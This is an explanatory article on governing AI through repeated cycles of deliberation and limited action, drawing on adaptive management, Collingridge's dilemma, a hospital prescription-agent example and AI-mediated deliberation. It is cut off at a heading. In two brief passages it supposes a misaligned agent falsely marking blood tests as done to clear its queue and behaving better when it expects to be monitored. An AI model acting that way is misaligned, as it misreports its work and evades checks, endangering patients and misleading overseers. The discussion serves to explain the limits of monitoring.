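# Repeated cycles of joint deliberation and limited action in governing AI

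## What the cycle is and where the idea comes from

The deliberation-action cycle is a way of governing artificial intelligence (AI) when nobody knows enough to settle a question in advance. The people responsible for an AI system discuss what to do with it and reach an agreement they expect to revise. They carry it out on a small scale, watch what happens, and then meet again. Political scientists, ecologists and philosophers of technology developed earlier versions of the idea from the 1950s onwards for other problems, including inflation and salmon fishing.

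The cycle has five steps. The parties deliberate, giving one another reasons and being prepared to change their minds. They agree provisionally, on a decision that binds everyone for now but that everyone knows is open to revision. They act within limits, restricting the audience, permissions, scale or duration of the action so that a mistake does limited harm. They observe the results, using measures they chose beforehand. Then they deliberate again when a trigger occurs, which is either a date fixed in advance or an event they had agreed would reopen the question. Without this last step, the cycle would be an ordinary pilot project, which can end in a rollout that was effectively decided from the start.

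An AI model is a program that a developer, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, produces by training. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the program predicts text and other data well, then adjusts them further so that it follows instructions. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line, so developers learn what a model can do largely by testing it. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in software or on the web to complete a task. It can open a record, fill in a form, check the result and choose its next action. Its permissions are the actions that the surrounding software allows. To deploy a system is to put it into use.

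### One turn of the cycle

Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to renew repeat prescriptions for drugs that patients take for years. The doctors want to spend less time on this paperwork. The pharmacists worry about patients whose drugs require regular blood tests, and a patients' representative wants to know whom to call when a renewal goes wrong. The group leaves open whether an AI system should prescribe at all, but agrees on an arrangement that everyone can accept for eight weeks.

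The agent will work for one clinic that treats high blood pressure, with a list of twelve drugs it may renew. It may renew them only at the existing dose and for 28 days, and it must pass every other request to a pharmacist. The group keeps warfarin, a blood thinner, off the list because it wants the agent's actions to be reversible, and a month at the wrong dose can cause a bleed in the brain. An action is reversible if the parties can undo it and repair its harm with a burden they can bear. Renewing a common blood-pressure tablet for an unneeded month is usually reversible.

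A pharmacist rechecks one renewal in four. The group will meet at the end of the eight weeks, or at once if the pharmacist finds a third renewal that a human should have refused. The pharmacist finds the third in week five. All three patients had missed a blood test, and in each case the agent had treated an appointment for the test as evidence that it was done. The clinic calls the patients in, and none has come to harm.

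The second meeting is mostly about appointment records, which nobody had mentioned at the first. It goes faster because the question is now narrow and the group has the facts. The group removes the five drugs that need blood tests until the agent can read the laboratory's results directly. It keeps the other seven and adds a second clinic, again for eight weeks. The doctors and pharmacists still disagree about AI prescribing in general.

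The agent here made a plain error, but it was not misaligned. A misaligned AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend, as an agent would if it marked blood tests as done to clear its queue. The difference matters for the fourth step because such an agent might also behave better on the renewals it expected a pharmacist to recheck.

### A task, a release, a rule

The hospital example is an eight-week decision about release, meaning who gets to use a system and for what. The same five steps can also be used within a single task given to an agent, or in the slower process of writing and revising rules.

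| Scale | Who deliberates | Provisional agreement | Typical limit on action | Rough length of one turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A task | A user and the AI agent | A plan for the job | Approval before risky steps | Minutes to days |
| A release | The developer's staff and managers, outside testers, customers such as the hospital | Who may use the system, and for what | A small audience or a short list of uses | Weeks to months |
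| A rule | Legislators, regulators, companies, the people affected | A law, a standard or a company policy | Narrow scope or an expiry date | Months to years |

One morning the agent may have forty requests. It proposes to renew thirty-four and pass on six. The pharmacist adds two more to those being passed on, lets the agent complete ten renewals, checks them and tells it to continue. At this scale the AI system takes part in the deliberation, in the modest sense that it proposes a plan and can answer objections to it.

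Several AI developers have published safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will assess and limit catastrophic risk. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is one example. These frameworks commonly set capability thresholds, levels of AI ability at which the developer must take stronger precautions or make a new decision. Each release of a model is an action under the framework's rules. Staged deployment is the practice of widening access to a system in steps, with a decision between steps.

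Making rules for AI can take years. In *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, Reuel and Undheim (2024) describe the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021. The Act was approved in March 2024, with its parts taking effect six to 36 months later. During the negotiations, foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build applications, spread through the economy. They did not fit the Act's original risk tiers, so legislators had to add provisions for them midway. Reuel and Undheim argue that if these models had taken off a little later, the Act might have been largely ineffective for them.

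The scales depend on one another. A law determines who may prescribe, the hospital's agreement determines which drugs the agent may renew, and the pharmacist decides about this morning's forty. Information has to travel back up, from the pharmacist to the legislature. One pharmacist's note about the misread appointments may become a fault report to the developer and eventually, if enough hospitals send similar reports, a reason to change a standard. Developers can release several models in the time a legislature needs to pass one law, so the reports that reach it may concern systems that few people still use.

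### Five sources of the idea

The argument for small steps comes from the political scientist Charles Lindblom. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"*, Lindblom (1959) imagined an administrator who has to make policy on inflation. Under the textbook method, the administrator would list every relevant value and work out how much of each to trade for the others. They would then set out all possible policies, from strict central control without prices or markets to an entirely free market, and choose the one that scores highest. Lindblom called the inquiry this would require "prodigious". The administrator could instead start with one fairly simple goal, such as level prices, perhaps add a few others, and set most values aside for the moment.

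This changes what counts as a good policy. The University of Utah's *"Muddling Through"?*, a teaching summary of the essay, compares the two tests. Under the comprehensive method, a policy is good if it is the best means to ends that people have already fixed. Under Lindblom's method, it is good if analysts agree on it, whether or not they agree on the ends. The hospital's group reached agreement this way. The drawback, as Lindblom acknowledges in his own scheme, is that the analysis leaves out important outcomes, options and values. A later assessment, *Incrementalism: Dead yet Flourishing*, finds that the criticism of comprehensive planning has held up well, while the case for incrementalism as a strategy has a more mixed record.

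A series of small steps corrects itself only if somebody checks the results. The ecologist C. S. Holling made this checking part of the plan in what he called adaptive management, in which managers of an uncertain system treat each decision as a test, monitor the results and revise the decision accordingly. In the foreword to *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (Holling, Bazykin and colleagues, 1978), Martin Holdgate of Britain's Department of the Environment argued that nobody can confidently predict a project's effects at the start, so scientists and managers have to keep talking throughout and keep their plans loose enough to adjust.

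David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) explains the problem with waiting until a technology's effects are known, in an argument that has become known as the dilemma of control. People can still change a technology while it is young, but they do not know enough about its harms to say what they should change. By the time the harms are plain, change has become slow and expensive. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 its design was easy to alter, but nobody could foresee air pollution on a mass scale. Now everybody knows about the pollution, but other technologies have grown up around the car and would have to change with it.

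A technology becomes entrenched through people as well as machinery. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how groups with an interest in a technology's survival form around it and obstruct control. *Expect the Unexpected* (1979), a summary of Holling's approach from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria, gives a similar environmental example. Engineers diverted the Santee River into Charleston Harbor in the eastern United States. The diversion failed to improve the flushing of silt and raised the cost of dredging, but it also generated electricity, which made it politically impractical to send the river back.

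Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. If such a decision is wrong, people discover the mistake quickly and cheaply, it does little harm, and they can undo that harm quickly and cheaply. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), point out that later writers quote the dilemma far more often than they take up his practical advice, which included keeping several options open and preferring many small units to a few very large ones. The hospital's single clinic, which can go back to paper in an afternoon, is one such small unit.

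Croy makes the good objection that correctability costs money, and somebody has to decide how much of it to buy. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it either. Collingridge held that prediction is hopeless early on, which leaves no basis for saying which precautions are worth their price. Croy holds that most technologies fall somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late, and that some options under development, though perhaps not all, should be correctable. The cycle also needs some foresight at the beginning, although acting in small steps reduces how much. The hospital could leave warfarin off the list only because its pharmacists already knew which errors would be severe.

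Political philosophy explains why a person who lost the argument should go along with the result. Gutmann and Thompson (2004), in *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, describe a form of government in which citizens and their representatives justify decisions to one another, and in which the conclusions are "binding in the present on all citizens but open to challenge in the future". They give two reasons for keeping decisions provisional. First, human understanding is imperfect, so a decision that looks sound today may look worse given later evidence. Second, most political decisions are not unanimous, and people who opposed a decision are more likely to accept it if they have a chance of changing it later.

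The main example is health care in Oregon. In the early 1990s the state had to ration treatment under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. A commission ranked several hundred conditions and treatments, mainly by cost and benefit, and put capping a tooth far above removing an appendix. After a public outcry the commission held community meetings, where leaders presented proposals, citizens responded, leaders revised the proposals and citizens responded again. Most observers thought the new list was better. When legislators saw which treatments the budget would cut, they found more money. The process also revealed one of its own defects, which was that the poor citizens the policy would affect most were absent.

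Oregon is an example of repeated deliberation more than of the whole cycle, because the commission revised only a proposal. It does show that the cycle needs a way to make decisions when talk doesn't produce agreement. The meetings left disagreement that the legislature had to settle by majority vote. Gutmann and Thompson explain what "open to challenge" means using the 2003 decision to invade Iraq. Nobody could undo it, but critics could still dispute its justification and influence what came next. A decision can therefore be open to challenge and still be irreversible. For AI systems that can do lasting harm, the cycle requires decisions to be both open to challenge and reversible, and reversibility is much harder to get.

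The legal scholar Charles Sabel and the political scientist Jonathan Zeitlin extended the idea to many places at once. Their *Experimentalism in Transnational Governance* (2011) defines an arrangement with four elements. Central and local bodies, with outside stakeholders, set provisional goals and ways of measuring progress. The local bodies are largely free to pursue the goals in their own way. In return, they report regularly and submit to peer review, which compares their results with those of bodies that used other methods. The parties then revise the goals, measures and decision procedures in light of the review. If ten hospitals let AI agents renew prescriptions under ten different sets of limits, and had to publish comparable results, they would learn things that no single hospital could learn alone.

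An earlier paper, Sabel and Zeitlin's *Learning from Difference* (2007), is more exact about agreement. In the European Union's rule-making, they write, people need consensus to make a decision that cannot wait, and they continue the discussion afterward. Newcomers can join when the decision is revised if the others come to see their views as indispensable. Sabel and Zeitlin have doubts about the approach outside Europe. Many parties with sharply different views may be unable to agree even on provisional first goals, and one powerful party may be able to block every proposal. In 2011 they were unsure how well several of the international arrangements would work.

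### The two rivals

Two simpler alternatives to the cycle are to settle the rules before anyone acts and to let people act and repair the damage afterwards. The case for each is stronger than advocates of adaptive governance tend to acknowledge.

The case for settling the rules first is strongest where a first mistake cannot be corrected. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot recall the copies, whatever it learns later. Stability also has value of its own. Reuel and Undheim, who favour adaptive rules for AI, acknowledge that political thought has long treated stable legislation as a condition of due process and legal certainty. They also list dangers of adaptive rules, including weak oversight and industry capture of the regulator.

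If a rule is open to revision, whoever is strongest at the time can revise it. In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser describe the reaction when the European Commission announced in autumn 2025 that it would revise the AI Act, parts of which had not yet come into force. Commentators attributed the decision to pressure from the Trump Administration, and groups such as European Digital Rights and Access Now feared for protections they had worked hard to win. Gutmann and Thompson themselves accept that some results are rightly more settled than others, and that no generation needs to reargue slavery.

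However, it is hard to know what to forbid. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser recall that in the early days of steam trains, the authorities worried that passengers would die from lack of oxygen above 20 miles an hour and neglected the boilers, which exploded. This supports acting first, since early rules may guard against the wrong danger and wide use exposes faults that no committee would think of. Delay also harms people, such as a patient who runs out of tablets because a doctor is behind with the paperwork. Croy notes that a less flexible course can be reasonable when time is short, as in the search for a cure for AIDS. And a developer can often correct software for all its users within a day. Where mistakes are small and visible, and whoever makes them bears the consequences, it may be a waste of effort to convene a group and set triggers.

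Regulating AI early runs into the problem Collingridge described, that a technology's effects are hard to predict at that stage. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser compare waiting to letting pollution run its course before cleaning it up, and they add that leaving a technology alone is itself a decision with consequences. They consider the choice between acting early and waiting a false one because it assumes that a society can regulate AI only once, whereas people can change rules as they learn.

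That seems right, but only if the first mistake is survivable and the parties do go back and look. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser are not especially hopeful about the second condition. Agreement on rules is hard to win and institutions favour stability, so rules tend to persist even when new evidence counts against them. A limited action can become hard to reverse in the same way. By the eighth week the hospital's doctors will have grown used to their free hours, and some of them will find reasons to skip the meeting. A trigger fixed at the start, before anyone depends on the agent, at least obliges them to hold the meeting.

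## How adaptive management learns from its own actions, and how well it has worked

People learn little from a second meeting if nobody at the first wrote down what they expected to happen. Adaptive management, which Holling and a fellow ecologist, Carl Walters, developed in the mid-1970s, makes these predictions explicit. The managers of a river or a wildlife population set out their competing beliefs about how it works, act, and then become more confident in the belief that best predicted the result. Rist and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive management*, give two reasons why the method appeared then. Scientists had realised how uncertain the effects of management were, and they were frustrated with attempts to forecast from models that combined what they did know.

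The US Department of the Interior, whose agencies run national parks, wildlife refuges and dams, has a technical guide to the method, *Adaptive Management* by Williams, Szaro and Shapiro (2009). The guide describes nine steps, five to set up a project and four that repeat for as long as it lasts.

### The nine steps

The managers begin by finding the stakeholders, the people and organisations who use the resource, influence it or have an interest in it. Stakeholders have to commit for the length of the project and agree on its scope, its objectives and the actions worth considering, but they need not agree on what those actions will do. Williams and colleagues want a group broad enough for its disagreements to reflect the uncertainty that the project will investigate.

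The second step is to choose measurable objectives. "Improve water quality" is too vague, but a 25 percent increase in the diversity of amphibians in one watershed would be specific enough. This is stricter than Lindblom's approach, in which people could agree on a policy while disagreeing about its purpose. Adaptive management can help with disputes about consequences, but not with disputes about objectives. The hospital's doctors and pharmacists could disagree about AI prescribing, but they would still have to agree on what to count, such as hours saved and renewals that a human should have refused.

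Next they list the possible actions. Managers learn more from trying a few very different actions than many similar ones, because ordinary variation in weather and populations hides the effects of small differences. In the Five Rivers project, on 32,000 acres of forest in coastal Oregon, managers compared three treatments: closing roads but otherwise leaving plantations alone, thinning plantations lightly and often, and thinning them heavily and then closing the roads for 30 years.

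The fourth step is to write down rival models. A model here is any account of the system definite enough to yield a prediction, and it can be a sentence or two of plain description. The models must predict different results from the same action, because otherwise finding out which one is right will not change what anybody does. The last part of the set-up is a plan for monitoring the quantities the models predict. Poor measurement can slow learning or, worse, produce misleading evidence for the wrong action.

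The managers then choose an action, monitor the result, compare it with what each model predicted, and choose again. Each choice depends on the current state of the system and on how confident they are in each model. Williams and colleagues distinguish this from trial and error, in which people change course after a failure without having said why they expected success. They then have little idea what to try next.

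From time to time the parties also review whether they have the right objectives, options, models and participants, which Williams and colleagues call double-loop learning. This should happen less often than the ordinary cycle, because managers cannot learn how to reach an objective that changes before the results come in. Johnson and Pine, in *Governing for Learning*, add a third loop, in which people reconsider the institutions that make the decisions. The hospital was learning in the first loop when it took five drugs off its list. Asking whether hours saved is the right measure would belong to the second loop, and asking whether the hospital should be making this decision at all would belong to the third.

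### The learning rule

Managers can compare results with predictions using simple arithmetic. Each model has a weight between 0 and 1, which expresses the managers' confidence in it, and the weights add up to 1. When a result comes in, the managers update the weights using Bayes' rule. They multiply each model's weight by the probability that the model had given to that result, then divide each product by the sum of the products so that the new weights again add up to 1.

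Suppose two biologists disagree about duck hunting. According to model A, most of the ducks that hunters shoot would have died over the winter anyway. According to model B, hunting deaths come on top of natural ones. Both models start with a weight of 0.5. After a long hunting season, the spring count falls by a tenth. The probability of this result was 0.2 under model A and 0.6 under model B. Multiplying each model's weight by its probability gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for model A and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for model B. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.4, gives model A a new weight of 0.25 and model B 0.75.

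A second year with the same result would move the weights to 0.1 and 0.9. If the probabilities were reversed in the third year, the weights would return to 0.25 and 0.75. Only the ratio between the probabilities matters, so a result that both models gave a probability of 0.4 would leave the weights unchanged.

The weights matter because they can change the decision. Suppose a long season is worth 10 units to hunters over the years if model A is right and 5 if model B is right, while a short season is worth 7 either way. At equal weights, the long season has an expected value of 7.5 and is the better choice. With a weight of 0.25 on A and 0.75 on B, its expected value falls to 6.25, and the short season is better. If the managers started from equal weights but could learn which model was right before choosing, they would expect 8.5 units (10 half the time and 7 the other half). That is one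 unit more than they would expect without learning, so the knowledge is worth up to one unit for that decision. If the short season were worth only 4, they would choose the long one whichever model was right, and monitoring to find out would waste money. Williams and colleagues likewise advise against adaptive management where the value of information is low.

The rule compares only the models on the list, a weakness that matters a good deal for AI. If model A had given the result a probability of 0.02 and model B 0.06, the weights would still have moved to 0.25 and 0.75, and model B would look like a success although it had predicted badly. The sum of the products would show the problem, because it would be 0.04 instead of 0.4. A very low sum can mean that the right explanation is missing and that it is time to go back to the set-up. At the hospital, for example, no list drawn up at the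 first meeting would have included the misread appointments.

Managers can be passive or active about learning. In passive adaptive management, they choose the action that looks best for the resource on present knowledge and learn what they can from the result. In active adaptive management, they also consider what they will learn from an action, and may choose one that looks slightly worse today because its results will help distinguish between competing models. The active approach can include a full experiment with randomly assigned treatments. Some writers instead call an approach passive if it improves a single model and active if it tests several. Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013), in *Adaptive management of biological systems*, prefer to distinguish the two by their aims. They also argue that the active approach is not always better. Passive learning is usually easier to carry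 out, and it is the sensible choice when more information would improve the results only a little.

### Duck hunting since 1995

The standard example of success is duck hunting in the United States, which the Fish and Wildlife Service has managed this way since 1995. The service started with four models of the mallard population, which combined two possible answers to each of two disputed questions: how much hunting reduces the ducks' chance of surviving the year, and how strongly breeding depends on the number of ducks in spring. Each model had its own predictions and weight. The original objective was the largest sustainable harvest consistent with the population goals of the North American Waterfowl Management Plan.

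Each year, biologists estimate the population from surveys, compare the estimate with the four predictions and update the weights. The Service then uses the updated models to choose a package of rules for the next season. The responsible agencies also meet to review the state of the birds, and the Service publishes its proposed rules for public comment, according to the U.S. Fish & Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management 2025 Hunting Season*. The "liberal" package for the Atlantic states in 2026–27 allows 60 days of hunting and six ducks a day, according to Delta Waterfowl's *Eastern Survey Area Duck Populations Remain Strong*.

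The larger changes came from the slower loop. Johnson and Pine describe how managers recognised that harvest size was a poor measure of what stakeholders valued, hunters' participation and satisfaction, and revisited the objectives, the options and the structure of the models. The scope has changed too, and the Atlantic states now set their seasons with a model covering green-winged teal, ring-necked ducks, goldeneyes and wood ducks. The third loop has produced little change. A 2012 revision of the waterfowl plan called for managing hunting and habitat together, but separate authorities still run them.

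Habitat may be the more important of the two. Split Reed's *Mallard Population Estimate Hits 33-Year Low* (2026) reports that the federal survey released on 1 September 2026 put mallards at their lowest in 33 years. The total for all ducks barely changed, from 33.9 million in 2025 to 33.4 million in 2026. In its *Waterfowl Season Outlook*, Ducks Unlimited still expects the Service to recommend liberal seasons again for 2027–28, because the Service's models continue to indicate that hunting at this level is sustainable. The scientists cited in the outlook attribute the year-to-year changes mainly to water and wetlands on the prairies.

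If they are right, the programme is running a careful experiment on a minor cause. It also learns slowly when it repeats the same package, because another liberal season reveals little about what a restrictive one would do. Liberal seasons may still be the right choice, but the programme may have learned less about hunting than 30 years of disciplined updating would suggest.

The programme had unusual advantages from the start. Federal and state agencies already surveyed the birds and had population models, and the parties already took part in a process that had to produce a decision every year. Williams and colleagues say that the designers deliberately built on these features. The annual decision looks likely to continue. Under a 2026 direct final rule, the U.S. Fish & Wildlife Service is to issue its hunting memorandum every three years but still decide harvest levels annually.

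### Why most programmes fell short

In *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?* (2007), Walters, one of the founders of adaptive management, counted more than 100 attempts at it, on problems from endangered desert fish to the Great Barrier Reef. Most had failed in the sense that nobody ever carried out an experimental programme. The handful that did carry one out had serious problems with monitoring.

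Westgate and colleagues searched the literature on ecology, fisheries, forestry and conservation and found 1,336 articles about adaptive management. Only 61, under 5 percent, claimed to be putting it into practice, and these described 54 projects. The articles gave quantitative results for 27 of the projects. In 13, the researchers compared the results with a model of the system. None of the 13 was a fishery, although much of the early work on adaptive management had been about fishing. Only three had run for more than ten years, according to the durations listed in the review (its text says four). The longest was the duck programme, at 25 years.

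Most of the 1,336 articles never set out to report a project, so the 5 percent is not a success rate. Thirteen out of 54 is a fairer figure, though it leaves out work that appeared only in books and agency reports. Another 58 articles described projects that were just starting. Walters counted a programme as a failure if it never ran an experiment, a strict standard that would exclude some useful passive management. More seriously, neither count measures whether adaptively managed rivers and forests ended up in better condition than others. The reviews do establish that people use the term "adaptive management" much more readily than they adopt the method.

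Monitoring is the most obvious obstacle. Williams and colleagues tell managers to expect adaptive management to be slow and expensive, though managers often expect it to be quick and cheap. Monitoring must be paid for before there are any results, and for years afterward, while governments cut budgets and officials change jobs. Westgate and colleagues suggest attaching experiments to work already under way, as researchers did in Australia when they built a replicated trial around ordinary logging.

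People are also unwilling to experiment. To test a policy, a manager has to admit publicly to not knowing which policy is best, which is uncomfortable for senior officials and the politicians above them. Walters noted in an earlier paper, *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems*, that people regarded experimental policies as too costly or as a risk to sensitive species. He also accused researchers and managers of "deplorable self-interest" for treating the approach as a threat. Sometimes the law forbids the treatment managers would learn the most from, such as burning a forest more often than usual.

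Even a well-funded programme can collect data that nobody uses. Johnson and Pine describe a typical restoration project whose managers call it adaptive, although nobody has written down rival hypotheses or said what will change if the results disappoint. Years later, the managers have plenty of data but have learned nothing. Johnson and Pine consider this predictable because agencies reward consistency and punish officials who admit that an earlier decision was wrong. In 2007, Walters put more of the blame on a shortage of people willing to do the hard work of planning and running a programme.

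The duck programme supports Johnson and Pine's view, because the annual season would have forced a decision whoever was in charge. But a legal duty is not enough by itself. Commenting on *New Paper Shows Participatory Adaptive Management Leads to Environmental Learning Outcomes*, Walters cites California's Marine Life Protection Act, which required an adaptive approach to marine reserves. Many people helped choose where the reserves would go, but few showed much interest in the monitoring needed to find out whether any of them worked.

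### How far AI meets the conditions

Adaptive management suits people who have a lot of control over a system but are very unsure what their actions will do. Where they are just as unsure but have little control, Williams and colleagues suggest planning for several scenarios instead. By this test, many uses of AI are good candidates for adaptive management. For example, a hospital controls an AI agent's permissions much more tightly than a wildlife agency controls hunters or ducks.

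Experiments are also much easier to run on an AI agent. Ecologists studying the Colorado River have only one Glen Canyon Dam and no second river for comparison. The hospital can test its agent on a thousand invented requests, half of them from patients who missed a blood test, before the agent renews anything for a real patient. This allows active learning without the usual risk of worse results during the experiment, although the agent may handle real records differently. Software can also log every action at little cost, but monitoring still has a cost because a pharmacist must judge whether each renewal was right. Unlike the ducks that biologists count, a misaligned agent might change its behavior because it is being monitored.

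Learning also requires similar decisions that recur. A single task provides many, since the agent handles forty similar requests in a morning, but releases are less frequent and each concerns a different model. Williams and colleagues discuss the comparable case of dam removal, which happens only once at each dam but can inform decisions about others in the same watershed. A developer can similarly learn from one release to the next, to the extent that the two models share faults. Legislators make similar laws too rarely for the method to work well, unless they can compare several places that chose different rules. Where a single wrong decision could do irreversible harm, learning from it would come too late to prevent that harm.

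Results must also arrive before the next decision. Duck biologists get them from an annual survey, while foresters may wait decades to see what a treatment did. Some harms from AI appear quickly and others slowly. The pharmacist found the missed blood tests within five weeks. But if pharmacists who no longer handle routine renewals slowly become worse at noticing unusual ones, the hospital might need years to find out, and by then it would have extended the arrangement many times.

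AI most clearly fails the condition of stability. Williams and colleagues point out that knowledge cannot accumulate if the system changes faster than people learn about it. Suppose the hospital had started with two models of its agent. Under the first, the agent reads records reliably and the pharmacist should find about one bad renewal in five weeks of checking, while under the second it does not and the pharmacist should find about three. If errors are independent, the probability of finding exactly three is about 0.06 under the first model and 0.22 under the second. Finding three would therefore change equal starting weights to roughly 0.21 and 0.79, a useful amount to learn in five weeks.

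Then, in week six, the developer replaces the AI model behind the agent. The weights now describe a system that the hospital no longer uses. Resetting them to 0.5 would discard everything the pharmacist learned, while keeping them would assume that the new version reads records exactly as the old one did. The right weights are probably somewhere in between, but calculating them with Bayes' rule requires an estimate of how alike the two versions are. Duck biologists have an easier task because mallards breed in much the same way from one year to the next.

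The hospital could insist on keeping one version for the full eight weeks, but it would then go without improvements, including safety fixes. It could also shorten the cycle to complete several before the next version arrives. A third option is to test beliefs that are likely to outlast a version. For example, "An agent that cannot see laboratory results will guess from the rest of the record" is more likely to remain true after an update than "This agent misreads appointments." The hospital can retest the first belief on each new version in an afternoon.

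## How people and AI systems reach a provisional agreement

The hospital needs only an afternoon to check a belief about its agent, but people who disagree about AI must first settle what the agent may do. AI systems now take part in such discussions in three roles. A mediator collects several people's views and drafts a text they might all accept. An adviser forms its own estimate of the right answer and argues with the person who has to decide. A party reviews a plan that concerns the AI system itself and has its objections recorded. A bias that is harmless in one role can ruin another. Taking a side, for example, is acceptable for an adviser but prevents a mediator from doing its job.

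### Agreeing on the act and leaving out the reasons

None of these roles requires people to agree on principles. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how people with different or unfinished theories can still agree on what to do in a particular case. For instance, many people want to protect endangered species, but for different reasons. Some believe that humans have obligations to nature, some worry about the stability of ecosystems, and others hope that an obscure plant will yield a medicine. They can all support the same law without deciding whose reason is best.

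The hospital's agreement is of this type, since the doctors and the pharmacists accepted it for different reasons. Sunstein gave several arguments for agreeing on a decision without agreeing on a full theory behind it. Leaving out the theory saves time and shows respect for people with opposing deep convictions. The losers also give up less, because they concede one decision without having to give up their view of the world. Finally, the agreement is easier to change when facts or values change. The last two arguments apply particularly well to a provisional decision. A pharmacist who concedes eight weeks in a single clinic has conceded little and can make the same case again in week nine.

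The weakness of such an agreement appears at the second meeting, when people who agreed for different reasons may interpret the same result differently. Three bad renewals might look to the doctors like a gap in the records that a programmer can close, and to the pharmacists like proof that no machine should prescribe. The hospital avoided most of this quarrel because the group had decided beforehand what counted as a bad renewal and how many would reopen the question. The less theory the parties share, the more exact they need to be about what they will measure and what results will make them reconsider. Sunstein also acknowledged that an agreement of this kind can be unjust, and that sometimes only a deeper argument will reveal the injustice.

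Stix and Maas recommended the same approach for AI policy in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). Researchers who worry about harms from present systems and those who worry about much more capable future ones had been treating each other as rivals. Stix and Maas argued that the two camps could support many of the same measures while still disagreeing about which problem matters more.

### A mediator that drafts and redrafts

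Somebody has to write the text that people with different reasons can all accept. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained an AI system, the Habermas Machine, to do this. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that legitimate decisions come from free and equal discussion. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) reported the results in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation*. Participants living in Britain discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

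Each member of a small group first writes down an opinion in private. A language model drafts many group statements from these opinions. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, based on that member's written opinion, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the most promising drafts. The members then rank those drafts themselves, and the winner becomes the group's first statement. Each member writes a critique of it. The system drafts new statements using the opinions, the first statement and the critiques, and the members vote again.

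The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares drafts two at a time. A draft that would beat every other in a head-to-head vote always wins. Suppose the hospital's group had five members and three drafts: use the agent in every clinic now, try it in one clinic for eight weeks, or ban it. Two doctors prefer immediate use, then the trial, then the ban. Two pharmacists rank them in the opposite order. The patients' representative prefers the trial, then the ban. If each member voted only for their favourite, the trial would come last, with one vote against two for each of the others. Head to head, it beats both immediate use and the ban by three votes to two. The Schulze method therefore picks the trial, which no member ranked last.

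Altogether, 5,734 people took part in the experiments. They preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time and rated the system's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. Participants' views also moved closer together during the process. The successful statements followed the majority but included the dissenters' arguments. Tessler and colleagues found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly whose members they chose to match the British population.

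A 56 percent preference is modest, and the human mediators were participants, not professionals. The stronger argument for the system is that it can draft a statement from hundreds of opinions in seconds. But a statement that everyone endorses can still be false, and the system did not check facts. If all five people at the hospital had believed that warfarin was as safe to renew as a blood-pressure tablet, the winning draft would probably have included that error. The participants also wrote to the system instead of arguing with one another, so they gave each other fewer reasons than Gutmann and Thompson's account of deliberation calls for.

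Later research casts doubt on whether people want an AI mediator. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,850 people in Germany read a description of a deliberation. Some were told that humans would run it and others that AI would. Those who read about AI were less willing to take part and expected a poorer discussion, although the effect was weaker among people who thought AI was good for society. The experiment measured reactions to a description, whereas the participants in Britain had used the system, so both results may be right. Together they suggest that announcing an AI mediator could reduce attendance. A hospital that did so might lose the pharmacists who distrust AI most, and their objections are the most important ones to hear at the first meeting.

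Revel and Pénigaud, in *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), are more concerned about how the output is used. People's preferences depend partly on how and when somebody asks for them, so a different procedure might have found a different common ground. Revel and Pénigaud favour using such systems to discover where people could agree, but warn against using them to make binding decisions. In the cycle, the machine's last draft should therefore go to a meeting that can still reject it. Several of the machine's designers are cautious too. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, they explore whether it could help combine wide participation, an equal voice for everyone and serious discussion, which has long been difficult. They conclude that much of the necessary research remains to be done.

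### Members of the public and the rules for a model

Some AI developers have asked large numbers of people to help write the rules for their models. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, did this with about 1,000 Americans in 2023. The participants used Polis, an online tool in which people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis groups people who vote similarly, and the researchers looked for statements with support across the groups. A rule that one group strongly supported and another rejected was therefore unlikely to be adopted, even if it had a majority overall.

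The researchers turned the surviving statements into a constitution, a list of principles that a model uses during training to criticise and compare its own answers. About half of it overlapped with the constitution written by Anthropic's staff. The public's version emphasised objectivity, impartiality and accessibility more, and it more often described behaviour to promote than behaviour to avoid. The researchers then trained one model on each constitution. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the model with the public's constitution showed less bias across nine social categories. Anthropic later took a principle on respect for disability rights from the exercise and added it to the constitution for Claude 3, its main family of models in 2024.

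*Collective Alignment* (2025) describes how OpenAI asked people about answers instead of principles. More than 1,000 people in several countries ranked alternative answers to difficult requests and explained their rankings. Staff compared the rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave, and found that participants mostly agreed with it. Where they disagreed, OpenAI adopted some changes and held back others. It put off allowing erotica for consenting adults until it had done more research, and it declined to allow political content tailored to individuals because of the danger of large-scale political targeting.

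These exercises changed a few real rules, but they were closer to consultation than to agreement, because the company decided which suggestions to follow and the participants could not reopen the question afterward. Oregon's health commission went further by bringing citizens a revised list and asking them again. A developer could do the same by returning to the participants with the amended rules and examples of how the new model applies them.

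### An adviser that argues back

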